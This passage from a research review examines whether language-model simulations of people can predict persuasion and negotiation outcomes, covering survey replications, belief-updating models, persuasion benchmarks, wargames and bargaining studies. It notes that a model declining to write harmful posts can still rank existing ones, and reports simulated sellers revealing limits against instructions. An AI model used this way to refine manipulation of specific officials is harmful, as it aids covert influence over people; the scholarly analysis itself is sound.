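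Model quality made a large difference in the early tests. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested how well two OpenAI models could forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

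Nobody has fully explained the exaggeration, but it has some likely causes. A model processes the whole message, while many real participants skim it. The model also receives the message just before the question, which may suggest that the message should affect the answer. Variance compression could add to the exaggeration when researchers divide an effect by the spread of answers. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had 70% of the human spread, which would inflate an otherwise correct effect by about 43%.

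Simulations can also exaggerate effects outside surveys. In a 2010 experiment, Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote, and some versions showed which of their friends had already voted. Stanford researchers Shirani and Bayati repeated the experiment with 20,000 simulated users. Stanford's business school reports that the simulation correctly showed the message about friends to be more effective than a purely informational one, but greatly overstated its effect.

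More recent tests mostly show the same pattern: simulations predict the direction of effects correctly but their size unreliably. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real participants in three foreign-policy experiments, covering both individual and group decisions. The simulations recovered the direction of the effects in all three, though how closely they matched the real participants varied with the task and with how the advisory group worked. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to identify treatments worth testing on people.

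Field experiments are closer to real influence because they measure what people do in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple rule would do, such as always predicting that the intervention worked. The method performed worst on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, and attempts to influence officials often involve norms and ethics.

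### Choosing between messages

A simulation that exaggerates may still help someone choose between drafts of a letter if it ranks them correctly. The correlation of 0.85 probably makes this look easier than it is. It covers experiments on many different subjects, so part of it may come from telling strong kinds of intervention from weak ones, which is easier than ranking messages that all have the same aim.

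Megastudies, which test many interventions in one large experiment, come closer to that choice. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* also covers 15 of these, with 606 effects. The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects there, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human ones beat either alone. A planner who can afford experienced advisers would therefore gain something from adding a simulation, but shouldn't use it to replace them.

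Real differences between messages are also small. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that reading a model-written message typically moved people's support for a policy by 2 to 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Two competent messages might differ by a single point. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 14,000 people per message. Testing that many people is expensive, which makes simulation tempting but also makes its ranking of messages hard to check.

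Headlines are an exception, because websites test them on huge audiences. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran 32,487 experiments in which visitors randomly saw different headlines for the same article. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines whether a model's answers can be corrected to recover the real effect on clicks. It uses 417 of the Upworthy experiments, in which one headline asked a question and the other did not.

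The correction, called calibration, fits the model's answers to data from real people. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* tried two calibration methods on the Upworthy data. The simpler one, which fits a straight line, failed a statistical check, so dividing by two can't always fix an exaggeration, even one that looks consistent. Running more simulations doesn't help either, because it only measures the effect on the model more precisely, and the user could still be wrong about the effect on people.

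Calibration requires a record of how real people responded to similar messages, so it works best where such a record already exists and simulation is least needed. A media company has one, but someone planning to approach a single official rarely does.

Ranking messages can be harmful even when a model refuses to write them. Bickley describes how the *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. The model might refuse to write such a post, but a user could still give it existing posts and ask how people would react to each.

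### Which people does an argument move?

An average effect is weak evidence of how one target will respond. An argument that raises support by 3 points on average might move everyone by 3 points, or move one person in ten by 30 and have no effect on the rest. It could also persuade some people and annoy others. Someone trying to influence a single official needs to know which group that official belongs to.

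Simulations are worse at reproducing interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, than at reproducing main effects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found interactions of this kind, with larger effects among Democrats and among people who already somewhat supported the policy. *The AI interviewer* summarises a test by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

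Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from an experiment on how accurate people find information. They turned each participant's record into a separate prompt and asked language models for a rating from 0 to 10. The simulated participants reproduced several of the overall shifts in belief, but the size of the shifts, and which participants shifted most, depended on the model. If two models give different predictions about who is easier to persuade, a planner can't tell which is right without trying the argument on real people.

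Fine-tuning on past experiments helps when the new case is similar. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) found that training models on some conditions of a study improved their performance on the others by 71%. The training data included real people's responses to closely related treatments. A pollster could collect such responses from a few hundred volunteers before testing the next message, but someone planning to influence a rival could not.

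### Giving the listener a rule for changing its mind

Most simulated people consist of a description of who they are. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, add an equation for how they update their beliefs. The starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard account of how much evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

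The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. People often depart from this rule, and a formula known as Grether's model describes some of the ways they do so with two extra numbers:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

A person underreacts to evidence when β is below 1 and overreacts when β is above 1. When α is below 1, the person gives too little weight to what they believed before. Another rule, affine distortion, puts the new belief between the Bayesian answer and a reference point, such as the old belief.

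These differences can be large. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent.

| Listener | Belief in guilt afterwards |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% |
| Reacts too little (β = 0.5) | 33% |
| Reacts too much (β = 2) | 80% |
| Underweights the old belief (α = 0.5) | 67% |
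| Moves halfway from the old belief to the Bayesian answer | 35% |

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on transcripts of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They had a model split each trial into pieces of evidence and rate each one's strength. A program then revealed the evidence in three rounds, and a second model, playing the court, output a belief and a vote to convict or acquit. Large models could follow the different rules when the prompt described them, but small models often could not. The researchers trained small models by rewarding them for outputting the belief that the formula gave. This training reduced the error by 26.5% on listeners with more extreme values of α, β and similar settings than any used in training.

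The error in that figure is the distance from the formula's answer, so the figure shows that the models learned to follow the formula, not that they became more like people. In a second result, small models that practised persuading a mixture of listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that had practised only on Bayesian ones. This held even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which they had not trained against, but GPT-5-mini is also a model, so this result doesn't show how people would respond either.

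One part of the study does involve human decisions. For 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases, Cheng and colleagues estimated α and β from the verdicts and put the numbers in the prompt. With the stronger models, the simulated verdicts matched the real ones roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often than when the prompt described the judge's persona. The improvement is useful but modest. A verdict also records only the court's final decision, not how its belief changed during the trial, and the study treats the court as a single judge, although juries decided guilt at the Old Bailey. To use the method on one person, a planner would need a record of many past decisions by that person and the evidence they saw each time, which judges leave but few executives do.

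The choice of model still matters when the rule is the same. Cheng and colleagues told several models to follow a rule for motivated reasoning, in which people stay closer to what they already believe, and showed them the prosecution's strongest evidence first. After one round, GPT-5 convicted in 77% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 53% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 22%. (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 saw only a subset of the cases, which may account for some of the gap.)

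### Simulated people to argue with

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on how well they persuade simulated "clients" in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. The debates come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a profile of each poster from the topics they browsed and statistics about their language use. The same model then played the client according to this profile, which the persuader could not see, and rated on a 9-point scale how far the client had moved.

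Because the forum records who awarded a delta, Han and colleagues could check the simulated clients against real changes of mind. They took debates from the forum, removed the poster's last reply and had the client write a new one. The judge then rated how persuaded the client seemed. If the simulation worked, the ratings would be higher for debates in which the real poster had been persuaded.

The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen successful debate gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 50%. Simulated clients scored 66.9% with profiles and 60.5% without. When the judge read the posters' actual last replies, the score was 96%. The judge can evidently recognise a change of mind in writing, so most of the error comes from simulated clients giving in where the real person held out, or the reverse.

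This is the most direct evidence on whether a simulated person changes their mind when the real one does, and it isn't encouraging for rehearsal. The profile added only about six percentage points. The clients also had the advantage of reading the earlier part of a real conversation, in which the poster may already have started to soften.

Han and colleagues also asked five people to describe themselves and debate a persuader model, then had simulations of the same five debate it. Over 50 conversations, the judge gave the persuader an average of 4.94 for its effect on the people and 4.77 for its effect on the simulations. Scores for matching conversations correlated at about 0.45. The averages are close, but five people is a very small sample, and the judge could only infer from the text whether anyone had changed their mind.

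A profile may also record what someone believes without recording why, a weakness that *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) addresses. In the paper's example, two people want a restful weekend and think camping is exhausting. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first, while an offer to organise the trip might persuade the second.

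To build such listeners, an AI agent gathers fact-checks, official announcements and news about a disputed claim. It then writes profiles of five simulated people who see the claim differently, each with relevant experiences, sources they trust, arguments they have already heard and reasons that might make them reconsider. Another agent checks the profiles for consistency. The set has 1,000 people across 200 topics. Their backgrounds supported 85% of the personal details they mentioned in conversation, compared with 63% when the model had only a basic identity and an initial view.

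Zhuang and colleagues' comparisons with humans concern how the characters talk. Readers who did not know where the conversations came from rated the characters' personal reasons as easier to identify than those in an earlier benchmark, and the characters' way of speaking was closer to that in real conversations. Because the characters are invented, no real person's change of mind could confirm that the right argument worked. The camping example is plausible, but it does not show that the person with the leaking tent would really come along.

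### Persuading people without an accurate model of them

People who rehearse persuasion assume that understanding the listener better will make them more persuasive. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of what they know and want, and planning with it means using that understanding to work out what to say to change their minds.

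In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. For AI policy, for example, each proposal might raise or lower safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, three per proposal, but the target knows only five. The target starts out preferring a proposal the persuader does not want, and learning everything would lead the target to another unwanted proposal. The persuader wins by disclosing two particular facts and withholding the rest. In some games the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in others the persuader has to ask or guess.

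The researchers compared how well humans and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, persuaded three kinds of target: a bot that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had, a person paid to act on assigned values, and a person acting on their own values.

| Target | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, shown |
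|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did better than chance only when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. Otherwise, it disclosed too much information without first learning enough about the bot, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. This weakness hardly mattered against people. In games where people were assigned values and o3 could not see what they knew or wanted, it asked only 0.4 questions per game about these things, yet it won half the games. People often volunteered the information, and o3 gave them many facts and arguments, which seem to have persuaded them even when o3 had not tailored them to the person.

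So persuasion doesn't require an accurate model of the listener, at least when the listener is a stranger with little at stake. A person planning to influence someone could do fairly well without a simulation, so a simulation adds less than it might seem to. A minister who deals with lobbyists every day is probably harder to persuade than someone recruited online to discuss an unfamiliar policy.

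Information about the target may still help a great deal. With real opinions, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's answers to a few survey questions. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. If the result holds up, knowing a few true facts about what an official cares about could help more than an elaborate simulation that gets them wrong.

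*Ψ-Bench* reports a similar gain. Persuaders that could see the client's profile scored 18% higher on average for their effect on the client. But those clients were models acting out the same profile, so seeing it would help whether or not it resembled a real person.

### Too agreeable or too logical?

Simulated listeners could give in too easily because developers train commercial models to be helpful, and the people who rate the models' answers often prefer agreement. That training makes it harder for a model to play a stubborn person. The model also has no voters to face or colleagues to disappoint. The simulated Supreme Court justices who rarely objected when an advocate switched sides are one example of simulated listeners giving in too easily.

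The success rates in *A Thousand Faces* depend greatly on the set-up. DeepSeek wrote all the arguments, while the researchers varied the model that played the listener and judged the result. The table also gives results for INSPIRED, an older benchmark with its own characters, role-playing instructions and definition of success.

| Model playing listener and judge | Success on INSPIRED | Success on *A Thousand Faces* |
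|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99% | 20% |
| GPT-5 nano | 79% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85% | 5% |

A simulated listener who agrees 99% of the time is useless for rehearsal, since almost any argument appears to work. The much lower rates on *A Thousand Faces* probably reflect both its characters' reasons for their views and its rule of counting only explicit, unconditional acceptance as success. But the same characters were persuaded five times as often when GPT-5 nano played them as when Qwen did, so their resistance depends heavily on the model. In Han and colleagues' study, simulations of the five participants were, if anything, slightly harder to persuade than the participants themselves, which is some evidence against a general tendency for simulations to yield.

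*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed model agents in small social networks and had them discuss 55 policy statements. With a single persuader, average opinions generally moved towards the persuader's side. When a second persuader argued the opposite, opinions ended up much closer to those the model gave when it had no persona. Most important decisions have advocates on both sides, so a simulated debate about one may end near the model's default opinion, which users could mistake for the target's.

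Simulated people may also be too easily persuaded by polished reasoning, given the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found in their digital twins. In *Ψ-Bench*, ratings of a conversation's general quality correlated at 0.75 with ratings of its persuasive effect. Some correlation is expected, because good arguments should persuade people more often, but the same model played the client and gave both ratings, so a bias toward certain kinds of argument could have raised them together.

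Cheng and colleagues found that large models came fairly close to following Bayes' rule without any instructions, but convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even though the order should make no difference. People have a similar bias towards first impressions. It is unknown whether a simulated official has this bias to the same degree as the real one.

Moore and colleagues' games show that a planner who rehearses on an overly logical listener could underestimate how often people will be persuaded. They took the conversations o3 had with people and calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after the same disclosures. In the games with real opinions, o3 persuaded 66% of the people, but the bot would have agreed only 12% of the time. The people weren't necessarily choosing badly, because when two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its original choice,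 whereas a person might reasonably go along with the other player. In the games with assigned values, where the researchers could check the choices, people never chose worse than the bot and chose better in 19% of cases.

A simulation that is too agreeable would accept arguments that fail on the real person, while one that is too logical would reject arguments that would have worked. Changing the instructions can make a simulation stricter, but that only changes how many arguments it accepts. Making it accept the right ones requires knowing which arguments the real person accepts, and a planner who has never tried any on the target doesn't know that.

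## Can a simulated counterpart predict how a negotiation will go?

Rehearsing a negotiation requires predicting the other side's offers, threats and refusals over several rounds, each depending on the ones before. People role-played negotiations to forecast them long before language models existed. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the managers of the rival companies. The executives ignored the results because they clashed so badly with how they expected the market to behave. One of Contact's managers later told the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

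### People acting out real conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tested the idea on conflicts whose outcomes he knew. He used a method now called simulated interaction, in which role players act out a conflict and the researcher takes their decision as the forecast. In one case, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green simulated this strike with 110 people, nearly all students, in 22 groups of five.

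Each person first read a description of one role (a manager, a union negotiator or the mediator) and kept to it from then on. They then read an account of the dispute and negotiated, and could improvise and talk in private. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to call in the mediator. At the end, the players chose from a list the outcome that best matched their group's decision. In 18 of the 22 groups, that outcome matched the one in the real dispute. Two of those groups, which included working negotiators and professional mediators, were still arguing after an hour and a half, so Green counted the outcome they expected.

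*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined eight such cases. It compared the role players with students who simply read the material and made a judgement, and with experts in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on others' choices. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

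| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demanding government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker courting supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a phone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers divided over a new steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
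| Employee disputing her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

Role players forecast most accurately in all eight conflicts. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy further. The outcome that their groups reached most often matched the real one in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. When Green and a colleague asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess each method's accuracy, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role players (40%).

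Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested an easier alternative to acting out a conflict, which is to think hard about how each side sees it. Across nine conflicts, this hardly improved predictions. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, when guessing would have given 28%. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The gain therefore seems to come from the exchange itself, in which one offer provokes another and somebody takes offence, because a person working alone finds it hard to follow all of this in their head.

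The student role players had a short description of a job and its interests, and they supplied the rest themselves without imitating particular individuals in any depth. This is encouraging for someone who knows a rival's position but not much about the rival's character. The method may work less well with a language model, because the students reacted as people do when someone presses or insults them, and a model may not.

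### How secure is the human result?

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. The forecasters also chose from a list of three to six outcomes, and for six of the eight conflicts Green or others had compiled the list after the conflict was over. A planner facing a live dispute has to think of the possible outcomes first. For three of the conflicts, most of the five raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. Green therefore had them score each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Role players' forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

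The game theorists' forecasts may not be a fair test of game theory. The forecasters were unpaid volunteers, most of their forecasts took less than 40 minutes, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model.

A more serious concern is that the researchers were testing a method they already favoured. J. Scott Armstrong had promoted role playing for years and supplied much of the early data. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong says he told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that Green's 2002 paper would be accepted if he dealt reasonably with reviewers' concerns. Green's 2002 study also had a sixth conflict, about a drug company's board, in which the game theorists beat the role players. Armstrong left it out of his analysis because the role-play didn't represent the other side, the consumers. This reason wasn't arbitrary,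 since he had argued earlier that role playing suits conflicts with interaction, but leaving the conflict out lowered the game theorists' average from 37% to 28% and the role players' only from 64% to 61%. Armstrong asked for replications by people who expected game theory to do better.

Experts can also forecast without role players by comparing a conflict with similar past ones in a structured way. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (put online in 2021), found that experts who did this beat chance, though simulated interaction did best.

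Armstrong also describes a case in which role-playing was useful even though its most common outcome was wrong. An association of forecasters was negotiating journal royalties with the publisher John Wiley. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% from unaided judgement and 42% from role-playing. The contract was cancelled. Such a warning depends on different groups reaching different outcomes. Park and colleagues' simulations repeated themselves much more than real people did, so twenty runs of a simulated negotiation could agree far more than twenty groups of students would.

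### Language models in wargames

No published study seems to have used language models to act out Green's conflicts. The experiment would be inexpensive to run, although a current model might identify the Euphrates dispute despite the changed names. The closest evidence comes from wargames, in which teams decide how a government or company should act in an invented crisis.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play 48 games as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats approach an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team sets the rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams, including the discussion between players, and compared how often humans and models chose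 each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of similarity, and the comparison covers how often teams in general chose an action, not what any one team decided.

Telling the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, made no measurable difference to their choices. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Human teams that began with de-escalation turned to aggressive actions in the second move 65% of the time, while the models did so between 73% and 86% of the time.

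Those models are now old, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six that were current in early 2026 with American MBA students in four crisis exercises about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% (Grok 4.1) to 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to 16–33%.

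Random picks from menus of that size would agree between 17% and 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance. This may partly be due to the benchmark, because the exercises seem to have had only one group of students for each role, and a second group might not have agreed with the first very often either. Still, a negotiation may go through ten rounds, so a drop after only one is a bad sign for using the models to rehearse.

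All six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, and seldom reasoned as adversaries. They agreed with the students most on the wildfire scenario, where the parties largely want the same thing, and least on the Arctic one. Someone using these models to rehearse against a hostile rival would be practising with a simulated opponent that is too reasonable.

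How a simulated rival behaves may also depend on which company made the model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set frontier models against each other as the leaders of nuclear powers and found parallels with an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions. In that study, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them. The War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that such games are a good way to study language models but offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that humans control. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly treats its own experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as a replacement for human subjects.

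The CIA has worked with In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves US intelligence agencies, on a wargame system called Snow Globe. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe building characters modelled on historical foreign leaders from public sources such as Wikipedia. Unlike Lamparth and colleagues, they found that these descriptions could change the course of a game considerably. The article reports no comparison with what the leaders really decided, so it doesn't show whether the simulations can predict such decisions. In testing, a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this was out of character. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less.

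### Acting it out or forecasting directly?

People predict the outcome of a conflict better by acting it out than by thinking about it, but the opposite may be true for language models. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests models on situations in which many people act at once, including the board game Diplomacy and the prediction market Polymarket. On Polymarket, fine-tuned models predicted prices 24 hours ahead more accurately in a single step than by simulating the day step by step, even when the researchers kept feeding the simulation real trading activity. A step-by-step simulation builds each prediction on its own earlier ones, so early errors can carry forward. The models were also poor at learning how a situation would develop when the outcome depended on several people's combined actions, as it normally does in a negotiation. Market prices are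 very different from a pay dispute, but the result is a reason not to assume that the gain Green found with people also applies to language models.

Models can be good at predicting what people will do from a record of their conversation. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and paid human forecasters the same transcripts of people chatting before a laboratory game, and asked what the players would do next. GPT-5 did better in all three games, especially when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. A planner could not use this method before the first meeting, because it requires a record of the real people talking. After a first round of talks, asking a model what the other side will do next might be more useful than having it play the other side.

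### Simulated bargaining compared with human bargaining

Price negotiations are easier to score than crises. A deal is possible at any price between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller's lowest acceptable price was $225,000, and human pairs consistently settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, tended toward $225,000 whichever side they played. Several models playing the seller also revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. A buyer who rehearsed with such a seller would wrongly learn that low offers work and that sellers reveal their limits.

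Models sometimes accept moves that would annoy a person. In an example from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a simulated buyer offers $350, and the simulated seller refuses and counters with $375. A human buyer would normally raise the offer, but the simulated buyer goes below $350, and the seller still makes a deal.

A simulated negotiator can also get the same results as a person while bargaining differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and a purely statistical player in the same multi-party trading game. People made concessions out of a sense of fairness, the statistical player often refused offers, and the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Their total gains could still look similar, so a test that checked only those totals could pass a simulated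 counterpart that accepts nearly every offer.

The models in the first two bargaining studies were small or are now dated. Stronger models probably reveal secrets less often, but that doesn't mean they bargain more like people. A model that never concedes a point, or always finds the best possible deal, would also mislead a planner. This is a realistic possibility because models have made hyper-rational choices in economic games.

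### Setting a negotiator's personality

Researchers can vary a simulated negotiator's traits and see how the result changes. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, gave personas to simulated buyers and sellers and found that competitive and cunning personas got better results than altruistic and cooperative ones. Both sides were models, so this may show only that models give in easily to pressure.

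Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose doing this systematically. They describe a personality with two numbers, for example warmth 50 out of 100 and dominance 50 out of 100, and set them through the prompt, worked examples or fine-tuning. Personality tests, human ratings and analysis of the agent's messages can then check whether it behaves as intended. The researcher chooses what counts as success, which amounts to a score such as

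score = a × own gain + b × joint gain + c × the other side's satisfaction,

where the weights a, b and c depend on the question. Searching for the best personality means running many combinations. In steps of ten, each trait has 11 levels, which gives 121 personalities and 14,641 ways of pairing one negotiator with another. No laboratory could recruit and coach people for that, but models could get through it quickly.

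The paper sets out a method and a list of questions but reports no new experiment. It aims to make sense of mixed findings from studies of people. In one study, communicating warmly cost negotiators money when they were dividing a fixed amount, while in another, deliberate displays of positive emotion made deals more likely. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, that another model may express the same number differently, and that a model's warm manner need not reflect anything like a warm person's disposition. It is unsettled whether people respond to warmth from an AI agent as they would to warmth from a person. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest using smaller samples involving people to correct large sets of simulated negotiations.

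They count it as an advantage for research that an agent can stay friendly when treated with hostility and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last. In a rehearsal this is a defect, because real negotiators get tired, lose their temper and change their approach when the other side does, and a planner would want to know when that will happen.

### Does practice improve later performance with people?

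A simulated counterpart could be useful for practice even if it doesn't predict how anyone will behave. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a practice system on GPT-4. With an ordinary prompt, the simulated opponents gave in almost at once, whatever the user said. When the model had to rate before each reply how close the conflict was to being resolved, the opponents wouldn't give way at all. The final version also had the model choose a negotiating strategy, such as making a threat, appealing to a rule or discussing what each side needs, before writing its reply. Its opponents gave way only after the user had repeatedly tried to cooperate. The system also commented on the user's messages and suggested alternatives.

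The researchers recruited 40 people online and showed them all a four-minute video and a summary of the strategies. Half also practised with the system on three scenarios. Everyone then had a ten-turn text chat about a new scenario with one of the researchers, who played the other side without knowing who had practised.

| Average uses per conversation | Video and summary only | With simulated practice |
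|---|---|---|
| Discussing each side's interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Making a proposal | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threats and coercion | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appeals to rules or rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Scores on a written quiz rose from 11.3 to 13.8 out of 20, but that rise could be due to chance. The practice therefore seems to have helped people more with applying the strategies than with naming them.

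These are large effects on what people said, but the study did not measure whether they got a better deal. The researcher in the final chat followed much the same theory as the simulation, retaliating against threats and yielding to repeated cooperation, so participants were tested on the rule they had practised against. A rival who treats cooperation as weakness might have punished it. The design also does not separate the effect of the simulated opponent from that of the accompanying feedback, and a human coach reading a script might have done as well.

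A larger trial, of a negotiation coach called Trucey, was less favourable. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) describes Trucey, which adapts its advice to the personalities involved and includes a simulated rehearsal. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), 267 people prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off using Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a handbook with the same advice as Trucey. Trucey reduced fear more than ChatGPT did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But people who used the handbook felt more empowered than those who used either AI tool, by 0.4 standard deviations, and found it easier to use. In interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before the details, which is difficult to get from a chatbot that gives advice one turn at a time.

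This trial measured feelings, which may not match results. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, people in both groups rated themselves as less cooperative after the final chat than before training, including those who had just cooperated more than the others. Neither study had participants practise against a simulation of the specific person they would later face. Practising on a generic angry customer may already provide most of the benefit, in which case an accurate copy of the target would add little.

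### What the simulated counterpart doesn't know

An accurate copy would still lack facts that decide many negotiations. The most obvious is the other side's limit. If a seller accepts any offer at or above a private limit, then

chance of acceptance = probability that the limit is no higher than the offer.

Suppose a buyer knows only that the seller's limit lies between $220,000 and $240,000, with every figure equally likely. An offer of $230,000 then has a 50% chance of meeting that limit, and giving the simulated seller a more lifelike personality doesn't change that. The buyer has to put a limit in the prompt, or the model will generate one. Running the negotiation with several limits would show how the talks might go at each one, but the buyer still wouldn't know the seller's actual limit.

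Green's role players benefited from the cooperation of people in the disputes, which a planner such as a hostile bidder would usually lack. For the pay-grade dispute, Green interviewed all three of the main people involved and let them comment on his description. In the nurses' dispute, the chief negotiators on both sides cooperated. Accuracy averaged 55% for the four conflicts that Green and Armstrong described mainly from press reports and news archives, compared with 69% for the other four. With only eight cases, this is weak evidence that such help improves accuracy, and the 90% accuracy in the Euphrates dispute shows that public information is sometimes enough. Accuracy was only 40% for the takeover bid, the closest of the cases to a fight for control of an organisation.

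Outside offers can determine whether a tactic works. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which expressing anger won concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. A director with another buyer waiting might leave. A threat that worked in every rehearsal could therefore fail in the meeting because the planner didn't know about the other buyer.

A model has no career to protect. A union negotiator who settles for too little has to face the members, and an official who signs the wrong document may lose a job or end up in court. Students in a role-play don't face these risks, and they still did well, so the lack of real stakes may matter less than it seems. But students sit across a table from people who can embarrass them, and many hate to back down.

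People who have dealt with each other for years also remember favours, slights and broken promises, most of which nobody wrote down. Vaccaro and Curhan cite evidence that negotiators who are satisfied with one negotiation tend to get better economic results in the next. A simulation includes only as much of this history as the planner puts in the prompt, and the planner is likely to give a biased account of it. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute after learning which side they would represent. Each group interpreted the papers in its own side's favour, and the two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. If a planner writes the rival's side of the story with the same bias, the simulated rival will argue from the planner's version of events.

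## Can committees, courts and boards be simulated?

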